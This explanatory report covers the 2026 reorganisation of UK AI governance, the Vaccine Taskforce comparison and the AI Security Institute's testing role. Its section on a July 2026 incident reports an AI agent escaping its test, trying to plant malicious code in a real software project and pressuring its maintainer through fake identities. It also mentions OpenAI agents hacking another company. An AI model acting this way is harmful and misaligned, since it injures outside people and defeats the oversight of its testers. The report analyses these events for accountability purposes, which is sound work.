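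BEIS expected to spend £6.2 billion on buying vaccines and building the capacity to make them. The Vaccine Taskforce itself was expected to cost £91 million to run up to 2022–23. In December 2020 it had about 202 full-time equivalent staff, some 80 of them recruited from outside the civil service. By then, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest.

The government also changed its spending rules. The Treasury normally had to approve any BEIS investment above £70 million, but raised that limit to £150 million. The Cabinet Office raised its limit for commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. BEIS cut its internal approval time for the largest deals from four weeks to between seven and nine days. A new panel brought the relevant ministers together so they could decide at one meeting. Officials still had to write a full business case each time.

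This speed mattered because nobody knew which vaccine would work, or whether any would. In June 2020 BEIS put the chance of developing a vaccine and getting it to the public on schedule at between 26% and 77%. Its officials started with around 190 candidates and cut the list to 23, and the Vaccine Taskforce began detailed checks on 12 of those. By 8 December it had signed contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator had approved anything, and only one of the five contracts included a full refund if the vaccine failed.

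The regulator approved the first vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS began using it six days later. By the end of October 2021, the NHS had given about 87 million doses in England, and 85% of adults had received two. The Vaccine Taskforce had spent £3.3 billion by then, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). The report also cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented up to 128,000 deaths by September 2021.

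It is unclear how much of this was due to the Vaccine Taskforce. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, praised its work when she published her report on vaccines in April 2026. But her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's strength in clinical trials, existing scientific networks, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, and a flexible regulator. Bingham's team therefore started from a much stronger position than the AI Taskforce. Many government services still depend on paper forms, and an AI tool can do little with records that exist only on paper.

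### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The government's main claim is that a unit with a direct line to the Prime Minister can get unusual things done. Bingham seemed to agree when she stepped down, crediting "the mandate we were given by the Prime Minister" for the speed of the deals, according to *Government’s Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace*. Vallance has the same direct line, so the comparison is fair on this point.

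The comparison is much weaker on the goal. The Vaccine Taskforce set out to make a vaccine available to the people who needed it by the end of 2020, if possible, and anyone could check whether it had. Its founders left Covid treatments to others, despite the overlap in the work, to keep that objective clear. They took this approach largely from principles for running a mission that came out of a 2019 review Vallance had started. He presumably still believes in a narrow remit, yet he now chairs a body that is supposed to transform public services and bring growth to the whole country.

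The Vaccine Taskforce's single objective looks neater in hindsight than it did at the time. In 2020 the National Audit Office also listed international distribution and a permanent British vaccine industry among the taskforce's goals. Even in an emergency, with billions to spend, the Vaccine Taskforce did best on its narrowest goal, and the industrial work went less smoothly. In May 2020 BEIS announced £93 million to expand a new manufacturing centre and have it ready a year early, but by August the centre was expected to be fully running only two or three months early. Another facility, meant to provide capacity for 40 million doses that year, turned out not to be needed.

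AI is not a single product, so one target would leave out most of the AI Taskforce's job. The Taskforce could instead set several targets, by choosing a few services and saying how much faster or cheaper each should become and by what date. The July announcements contained no targets of this kind.

The two bodies also differ in what they can offer. Pharmaceutical companies dealt with the Vaccine Taskforce because it could sign a contract for tens of millions of doses. It bought for the entire UK, so a supplier had one customer to satisfy. Nobody buys AI for the whole public sector in this way. Departments, hospitals, police forces and councils mostly buy their own, from their own budgets and for their own computer systems. Unless the Treasury gives the Taskforce its own money or a say over how these organisations spend theirs, it will have to persuade each of them separately.

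Money would also let the AI Taskforce copy the most unusual part of the Vaccine Taskforce's 2020 approach, which was to back many candidates, expecting most to fail. DSIT called this a portfolio approach and admitted that it "is not usual in Government". It might suit AI, since a department could try several tools for the same job and drop the poor ones early. But a poor AI tool in a benefits office could delay claims before anyone noticed, whereas a vaccine that fails in a trial never reaches the general public.

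The Vaccine Taskforce was a temporary unit, and the Treasury approved money for it only up to 2022–23. In a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, its staff proposed a permanent agency to succeed it and wrote that the taskforce's pace "will be difficult to replicate in peacetime". By August 2021 the health department had taken over responsibility for buying vaccines. The AI Taskforce has no announced end date. That may be sensible, because changing how hospitals and job centres work takes years. But without a deadline like the one the pandemic created in 2020, a unit finds it harder to ask others to hurry.

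Rishi Sunak's government borrowed this model for AI before Burnham did. In 2023 it set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Officials described it in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* as "modelled on the success of the Vaccine Taskforce", with the same "delegated authority" and an initial £100 million. Its main job was research on the safety of advanced AI models, which a small group of specialists could do largely by themselves. The Vaccine Taskforce model suited that work better than it suits AI adoption, which depends on the cooperation of hundreds of organisations.

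The vaccine rollout is a closer parallel to the AI Taskforce's work. Like AI adoption, it depended on organisations that no central unit managed directly, in this case surgeries, pharmacies and hospitals. The Vaccine Taskforce was not particularly good at this part. In the summer of 2020 Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained that its senior boards lacked people with such experience. They got regular senior representation only in September. By August the health department, NHS England and Public Health England had each set up their own board to plan the rollout, and the health secretary had to put one person from NHS England in charge.

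The rollout then went well, partly because the organisers changed their plans. They had expected GPs and community pharmacies to give 56% of the doses, but they gave 71%. The National Audit Office credited the programme's success partly to balancing central command with room for others to act. It also cited the use of existing organisations where possible and good data that let managers step in early on problems. For the AI Taskforce, this would mean bringing in people who run hospitals and job centres before it chooses the tools. The published careers of Vallance and Ilott include plenty of experience in science, drug development and central government, but none in running a front-line public service.

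## Where did the technology department's AI work go?

The Cabinet Office, DBIST and DCMS now share the AI work that DSIT used to do. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI. DBIST handles most of the government's work with the AI industry, including data centres, computing power for researchers, semiconductors and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. DCMS is responsible for GDS, which includes i.AI, the team that builds AI tools for government. It is less clear who is responsible for AI regulation and the National Data Library, a project to make public-sector data easier to use.

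| Function | New home | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and the Taskforce | Cabinet Office (OPMC) | Official |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office (OPMC) | Official |
| AISI | Cabinet Office (OPMC) | Official |
| AI Economics Institute | Cabinet Office, with the Treasury | Official |
| AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure | DBIST | Official |
| AI adoption across the economy | DBIST | Official |
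| AI Growth Zones | DBIST | Official |
| AI Research Resource (public computing power) | DBIST | Official |
| Semiconductors and robotics | DBIST | Official |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DBIST | Official, though one press report differs |
| UKRI and other research funding | DBIST | Internal list that DSIT confirmed |
| GDS | DCMS | Official |
| i.AI | DCMS, as part of GDS | Follows from the move of GDS |
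| Telecoms and online safety | DCMS | Official |
| Cyber security policy and digital skills | DCMS | Press report of a ministers' letter |
| AI regulation | Probably DBIST | No official source names it |
| National Data Library | Unclear | No official source names it |

### Strategy in one department, policy in another

Early accounts of the reorganisation disagreed about where AI had gone. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), a summary from a regulatory news service, had AI policy moving to the Cabinet Office. Donna Phillips, who chairs an AI group at the Royal Statistical Society, thought responsibility for AI was moving to the business department. She feared the move would slow down work on regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*

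Both were partly right. The best official guide is the minister's page on the government website, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, which divides his job into two lists. The Cabinet Office list has AI strategy, the Taskforce, AISI, the AI Economics Institute and public sector adoption. The longer DBIST list begins with "AI policy" and also includes AI Growth Zones, the AI Research Resource, AI for science, robotics, semiconductors, Sovereign AI and "economy-wide adoption".

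The page doesn't define "AI strategy" or "AI policy". Judging by the other items on each list, strategy probably means deciding what the whole government wants from AI, and policy means the detailed work of helping the industry grow. For example, the Taskforce might decide that Britain needs much more computing power, and officials in DBIST would then work out where to put it and who could use it. Ministers described a similar division in a letter to Parliament in September. The Cabinet Office had overall AI strategy, while the business department kept some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

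The Cabinet Office got the job of setting direction, but most of the programmes that build or buy something went to DBIST. That is a little surprising if the decision to break up DSIT began inside the Cabinet Office, as City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported. The article cited people familiar with the discussions and said Burnham's team then approved the decision. No. 10 and DSIT refused to comment.

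Narayan is the minister for both halves, but the senior ministers above him "retain ultimate control over departmental spending and priorities", according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. If Jonathan Reynolds decided to spend less on AI infrastructure and more on another industry, the Taskforce could object and Vallance could take the objection to Burnham, but the Taskforce could not move the money itself.

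Narayan's official page gives AI adoption in the public sector to the Cabinet Office and adoption in the wider economy to DBIST. The July fact sheet had also put public-sector adoption in the Cabinet Office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Tom Loosemore, one of the founders of GDS, put AI adoption under the business department in his summary of the new structure soon after the announcement.

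Some organisations could still come under either heading. For instance, a private company that runs a care home for a council might want to use AI to plan staff rotas. The company is part of the economy, but it provides a public service with public money. The Taskforce's remit also includes economic growth, so it has a reason to take an interest in companies that officially fall under DBIST.

The Cabinet Office has taken over DSIT's half of the AI Economics Institute, and the Treasury remains the other partner. The Treasury and DSIT created the institute in June 2026 to research how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, as *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* explains. Its work should help ministers judge whether AI is bringing the growth they expect.

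### Computing power, chips and investment

DBIST's largest AI responsibilities concern physical infrastructure and money. AI Growth Zones are areas the government has chosen for new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The AI Research Resource gives researchers, businesses and start-ups free use of powerful computers. *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, the government's progress report, featured both prominently, and both are now on the DBIST side of Narayan's job.

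Two of these functions have names that are easy to confuse. Narayan's DBIST list includes "data infrastructure", which probably means data centres. An internal DSIT document, which the department confirmed to Computer Weekly, assigned "digital infrastructure", meaning broadband and other telecoms networks, to DCMS. A company building a data centre would therefore deal with DBIST about the site and might need to deal with DCMS about policy on the network that connects it.

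DBIST is also officially responsible for semiconductors. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers put quantum technology there too. Narayan worked on semiconductors as a junior minister at DSIT and is still the minister responsible for them at DBIST.

The Sovereign AI Unit, which some reports call the Sovereign AI Fund, has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and support them. Narayan's official page lists "Sovereign AI" under DBIST and not under the Cabinet Office, so the official position is that the unit belongs to DBIST. City AM reported in July that it was going to the business department, but Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* described its governance as split between that department and the Cabinet Office. The disagreement is understandable because the minister responsible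 for the unit works in both departments, and the Taskforce directs the strategy that the unit's investments are supposed to serve.

The UK government also moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to DBIST. The unit administers the law that lets ministers review company takeovers on security grounds, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* by BCS, the professional body for computing. The department that invests in British AI companies therefore also examines foreign attempts to buy them. This could help officials spot a valuable company before it is sold abroad. It could also put Reynolds in an awkward position, because he wants foreign investment and would have to decide when to refuse it.

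Research funding also went to DBIST. According to Computer Weekly's account of the internal document, the department oversees UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs riskier projects. The government's chief scientific adviser and the national technology adviser moved there too.

The UK government justified this grouping by saying that DBIST could support an idea from basic research to a growing company. The argument works quite well for AI. A university team could win a UKRI grant, train a model on the AI Research Resource, start a company and seek money from the Sovereign AI Unit, and one secretary of state would be responsible for all four stages. DSIT could already offer most of this, so the main gain is a closer link with the business department's other work, including the state-owned British Business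 Bank, which finances smaller companies.

### The digital teams

The July announcements moved GDS to DCMS but did not name i.AI, the AI incubator. The incubator was already part of GDS, so it moved too. Loosemore and Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government both described the incubator as being under DCMS. Dunlop pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that neither of Narayan's two departments contains GDS or the incubator.

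At the end of November, the team's page on the government website, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, still described GDS as part of DSIT. The page is out of date on this point, so the July fact sheet is the better source.

It is less clear where the Public Sector AI Adoption Unit, which worked alongside i.AI in GDS, went. The government sent GDS to DCMS and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, and the unit could fall under either. If it moved to the Cabinet Office, the reorganisation has separated the people who build AI tools from the people who persuade departments to use them. If it stayed in GDS, two departments now have teams working on adoption.

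DCMS's other new duties also affect AI. Koopman reported that the department was taking over cyber security, digital skills, broadband and oversight of the technology sector. It was also due to become responsible for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Many AI tools use personal data, so the regulator's decisions can determine whether a department may use a tool. Online safety also moved to DCMS, and Narayan no longer deals with it.

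Some related work was never in DSIT and did not move. *After DSIT*, from the Institute of Directors, a business group, notes that Skills England, a body under the Department for Work and Pensions, handles work on AI skills. The National Cyber Security Centre, which gives technical advice on defending computer systems, remains part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. So although DCMS makes policy on digital skills and cyber security, other organisations do much of the practical work.

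### Regulation and the National Data Library

*Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, the official description of a DSIT post that Feryal Clark held from 2024 to 2025, lists AI regulation, transparency and ethics among the minister's responsibilities. Narayan's current page doesn't list any of these. They probably fall under "AI policy", which would put them in DBIST.

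The reorganisation may not have caused this omission, since regulation is also missing from Dods Political Intelligence's list of Narayan's responsibilities at DSIT from September 2025. Regulation may have been dropped from the minister's formal job description the year before, while officials continued to work on it.

Even if DBIST is in charge, it would need the other two departments' help to write new rules for AI. The Intellectual Property Office, which deals with copyright, went to DBIST, according to the internal document. Online safety law and data protection went to DCMS. AISI's experts on advanced models are under the Cabinet Office. DSIT had nearly all of these in one place, although it shared oversight of Ofcom, the communications regulator, with the culture department.

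It is less clear where the National Data Library went. The library is meant to let researchers, public services and companies use valuable public-sector data responsibly. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch was the DSIT minister responsible for it from 2024 to 2025, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety*. She was also a minister in the business department at the time, so her old job does not clearly show which of the two successors took it over.

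The library could reasonably go to either department. GDS knows how public bodies store and share data, which favours DCMS. DBIST has the researchers and companies who would use the library, and "data infrastructure" on Narayan's list could be read broadly enough to include it. The choice of department matters for AI adoption because tools for public services are often limited by the records they can access.

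### The letter of 8 September

For seven weeks Parliament had no detailed official account of which department was getting which work. On 3 August Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Louise Haigh, Reynolds and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). She asked whether a list published in the press, showing where each DSIT team was going, was accurate. She also asked when each team would finish moving, when ministers would receive their final responsibilities, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have their own ministers.

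Onwurah saw some merit in spreading technology policy across government. But she complained that ministers had not confirmed the details, which worried her committee and "the thousands of civil servants affected" (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). She asked for a reply by 21 August.

Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy replied jointly on 8 September, 18 days late. The committee published their letter the next day, according to its publications page.

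The letter confirmed the main division of AI work: DBIST had AI growth, investment and infrastructure, the OPMC had AISI and adoption in the civil service, and the Taskforce would drive overall strategy. It also set out DCMS's new digital duties. Much of this matched the earlier reports, but civil servants and companies could now rely on an account that all three secretaries of state had signed.

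The ministers also admitted that they had not finished. Koopman reported that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff were still waiting to learn where they would work. MLex added that some corporate functions were also unsettled. These teams, which handle matters such as finance, personnel and computer systems, are hard to divide because each served the whole of DSIT, while the policy teams that depended on them were leaving for three different departments.

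This delay was not unusual, since officials had planned more than ten months for the simpler transfer of 2024. But it still held up people who needed decisions. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

The ministers expected to settle the remaining arrangements by the end of September, but it is unclear whether they did. The committee's publications page lists no second letter announcing that the work was complete. Narayan's official page had a full list of his duties by late November, so the government had at least settled the AI minister's job by then. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the closure notice on the government website, describes the split among the three departments in the past tense but does not list which teams went where.

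### How a department would roll out an i.AI tool

If the Department for Transport wanted all its staff to use a tool that i.AI had built to summarise letters from the public, four bodies would be involved under Burnham's arrangement.

The Taskforce sets the policy on adoption, so it could encourage Transport to use the tool and help other departments copy the idea, but it could not order Transport to go ahead. Transport's staff are civil servants, so the project would also fall under the Cabinet Office's responsibility for AI adoption in the civil service. A project in a hospital or a council would fall only under the Taskforce's broader remit.

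The people who build and maintain the tool work for i.AI, inside GDS. If Transport needed the tool changed to read its older records, it would have to ask i.AI, which might already be busy with requests from other departments. Nandy, the secretary of state responsible for GDS, could change its priorities. Narayan has no post in DCMS, so he could only ask Nandy to do so, or ask Haigh to raise it with her.

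GDS also sets the technical standards. If the public used the tool directly, it would probably have to pass an assessment against the Service Standard, the government's rules for online services. The letters would contain personal data, so Transport would also have to comply with data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces.

Transport would normally pay to introduce the tool, train its staff and connect it to existing systems. DCMS pays to run i.AI because it now contains GDS. It is less clear who would pay for changes that only Transport needed. The Taskforce has announced no fund for such changes, so if both departments refused to pay, it would have to persuade one of them or ask the Treasury for the money.

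If the tool left an important fact out of a summary and an official wrongly rejected a complaint as a result, the transport secretary would have to answer to MPs, because Transport made the decision. The department's permanent secretary would answer for its spending. MPs could also question Nandy if the fault lay in the software, and Haigh or Narayan if the Taskforce had pressed Transport to introduce the tool before it was ready. Each department would have some grounds for blaming another.

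Haigh may be able to settle such disputes before they reach Parliament. She is also Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, and under Starmer the holder of that office chaired the group overseeing digital government. If she has kept the group, she could use it to bring Nandy, Narayan and the Treasury together. Transport now has to take its questions about adoption policy to the Cabinet Office, and those about the tool and the technical standards to DCMS. Before July 2026, it could have taken them all to the technology secretary.

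## What changes for the AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from DSIT to the centre of government in July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, who had already answered for it in Parliament as a junior minister at DSIT, remained its minister. AISI still tests advanced AI models for dangers, and it still needs the agreement of the companies that make them. The move brought it closer to Burnham and put it in the same office as the Taskforce, whose job is to spread AI through the public sector.

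### What the institute does

AISI is a team of researchers inside a government department. It mainly tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, before and after release. It tested more than 30 in its first two years, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025).

To test a model's hacking skills, AISI's researchers turn it into an agent by giving it software tools and letting it work through many steps alone. They put the agent in a simulated computer network and set it a problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. They can also switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the model itself, and a test with the filters on might only show how good the filters are.

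The results give ministers a measure of AI progress that does not come from the companies. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could handle reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Other AISI researchers have run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

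AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that testers in other countries, including the US, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Within government, AISI's job is to build up evidence on AI risks "to inform government decision making" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026). It does not license models and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

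The predecessor of the AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million in 2023. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The Cabinet Office gave no budget or staff numbers for AISI when it announced the transfer in July, so it is unclear whether the move changed either.

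### From safety to security

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up under Ian Hogarth and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In October 2023, Scully told Parliament that the taskforce would "drive forward critical work on AI safety and research" (*AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). It became the AI Safety Institute the following month, when Sunak held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

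Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He told Parliament the same day that the institute's work did not centre on "freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of DSIT dealt with.

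Kyle presented this as a clearer label for what the staff had always done. Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus had been on security "from the start", according to Sims, a security industry journalist. But some of the work was new. AISI set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and formed a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security.

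The narrower focus matters more now that AISI shares an office with the Taskforce, because people may assume that it checks the tools the Taskforce wants hospitals and job centres to use. AISI might find that a model underneath such a tool is easy to hack, but it would not normally ask whether the tool treats disabled claimants unfairly. DSIT gave the work on responsible AI in the public sector to GDS, which is now in the culture department.

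### Testing by permission

No law requires developers to show AISI anything. At the Bletchley summit, leading companies agreed to give governments early access to their models, but some did not keep this commitment. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and called on the next government to identify the developers responsible.

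The Starmer government considered changing this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that DSIT was drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary promises binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length public body. Ministers fund such bodies but do not manage them from day to day. By 2025 ministers sounded less keen. When an MP asked that July whether AISI would get legal powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer in October.

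In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider a law requiring tests before release if one seemed useful, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", since only the US had anything similar. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company.

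Later that month AISI lost some of its access. Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organisations, and not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

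The White House dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take its access for granted.

AISI had been at the centre of government for two months by then, but this did not protect it. A Prime Minister is better placed than a technology secretary to raise such a problem with the White House, but it is unclear whether Burnham's office had anything to do with the reversal.

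The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee of MPs also pointed out that nothing obliges a company to act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. Even a new law would have limits, because most of the leading developers are in the US or China. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to obtain one that the White House had told an American company to hold back.

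### What moved and what stayed

| | Under DSIT | At the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for AISI | Narayan, in the lowest ministerial rank | Narayan, as a minister of state who attends Cabinet |
| Senior minister | Liz Kendall | Louise Haigh |
| Link to the Prime Minister | An adviser in No. 10 who also worked at AISI | AISI is in the Prime Minister's own office, the OPMC |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
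| Budget | Part of DSIT's | No figure announced |
| Publication | Mainly AISI's own website | Mainly AISI's own website |

The change of senior minister may bring AISI more attention from the Prime Minister and less from the minister who formally oversees it. Kendall ran a department in which AI was one of the main subjects, so she had good reason to know what AISI was finding. Haigh is closer to Burnham, but she is also responsible for the rest of the OPMC.

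AISI already worked routinely with the security agencies before the move. When Kyle renamed AISI, he said that it would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. In March 2026, while AISI was still in DSIT, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that it worked with "the national security community". The move may make meetings with the agencies easier to arrange.

It is also unclear whether AISI will share in the new money for AI security. In September Narayan announced £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say that any of it would go to AISI.

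### Jade Leung's two posts

On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. She gave up her jobs as Burnham's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She was also taking a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said that a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister would follow "in due course", so her Taskforce post did not replace the one in No. 10.

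Leung helped build AISI, and she can now tell the Taskforce about a security problem while it is still choosing its projects. That is much cheaper than finding the problem after a hospital has bought the software. But if AISI and the Taskforce disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to use, she would have a duty to both, and the Cabinet Office did not say which should come first. The risk of conflicting duties is smaller because she runs neither body. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are AISI's directors, and Ollie Ilott runs the Taskforce.

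Ilott was AISI's founding director, so the Taskforce's senior official and its security adviser both come from the institute. They are unlikely to ignore AISI's warnings, but they may find it harder than an outsider would to notice its mistakes.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI had a serious incident in its own testing within days of the reorganisation. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project, and had used fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of harm outside them.

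The same exercise involved 122 test runs on several models. The AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two.

AISI's own decisions helped make this possible. It had given the agents open internet access. It also had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran, so the activity went on for about three days before anyone noticed. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs also led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem without going beyond the test, though it misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In August AISI could not yet say how far the agent had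 believed it was in a fictional exercise.

For some weeks it was unclear who in government was accountable for the incident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT on 6 August, and the Commons was away until September. On 7 September Narayan, as a Cabinet Office minister, gave Parliament a written statement that also covered similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, which was fairly blunt criticism of a body he was responsible for.

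So the Cabinet Office answers to Parliament for AISI's conduct, but it is less clear who checks that conduct independently. AISI investigated the incident itself and searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but AISI was itself negotiating the review's scope with METR. If a company had an accident like this, ministers could ask AISI for an expert opinion, but they have no equivalent body to consult about AISI.

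MPs had trouble reaching AISI too. On the day of Narayan's statement, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then suggested a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and copied the letter to Narayan.

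De Zoete appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, on a panel with Cat Little, then still permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general at DBIST, according to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). On 8 July, only two witnesses, Kendall and her permanent secretary, had answered questions on all of DSIT's work, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

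In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" and wanted the government to protect the institute's access to models and its ability to recruit. But the committee wrote that AISI was not a regulator, and that ministers accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

### Faster warnings, and pressure to soften them

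A tester close to the Prime Minister should be able to warn him quickly, as AISI did on 29 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham quoted them to a committee of MPs while arguing that humans must stay in control of AI. His office published the letter that afternoon.

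It is hard to say how much of this speed came from AISI's new location. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, so he was already paying attention to AI and may have asked for the letter himself. AISI's people also had good access before the move. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported jointly to the Prime Minister, and Leung later worked for both AISI and No. 10.

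The letter is weak evidence that AISI can say things ministers dislike, because Burnham was happy to repeat it. A harder test would be a finding that hindered the Taskforce's own work. Suppose that, a week before the Taskforce was due to announce a model's use in hospitals, AISI discovered that the model could be tricked into revealing patient records. Narayan is responsible for both bodies, and Romeo is the senior official of the office that contains them. Either could do damage without suppressing the finding, by asking AISI to wait until after the announcement or to describe the problem in vaguer terms.

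This conflict also existed in DSIT, where Kendall was responsible for promoting and testing AI, and Ilott managed both as director general. But the Taskforce carries the Prime Minister's name, so an awkward finding about the government's AI plans would now embarrass Burnham, rather than mainly a technology secretary as it would have under Starmer.

AISI's record since the move is encouraging, though short. It published an account of its own failure within about ten days of discovering it, and named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved even though it depends on both companies for access. That reliance is probably a bigger threat to its independence than anything Narayan might ask for, because a company that disliked AISI's findings could stop sending it models.

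AISI has no legal right to publish its findings, so ministers could change its publishing practice without asking Parliament. Something similar happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which also had no basis in law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to lead the use of AI in public services, arguing that this would overstretch its technical staff. Following their advice would also mean that AISI didn't have to test its own projects.

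Turning AISI into an arm's-length body, as DSIT reportedly once planned, would give it more protection. But it would also move AISI further from the Prime Minister, and some of its work depends on being inside government. Security agencies may share less with an outside body, and companies may be more willing to hand an unreleased model to a government team than to a separate organisation. As a smaller step, Burnham could keep AISI where it is and publish a rule that its directors, not ministers or the Taskforce, decide what it publishes and when. The rule would need an exception for secrets that could help an attacker.

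## What was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and how much of it had been delivered?

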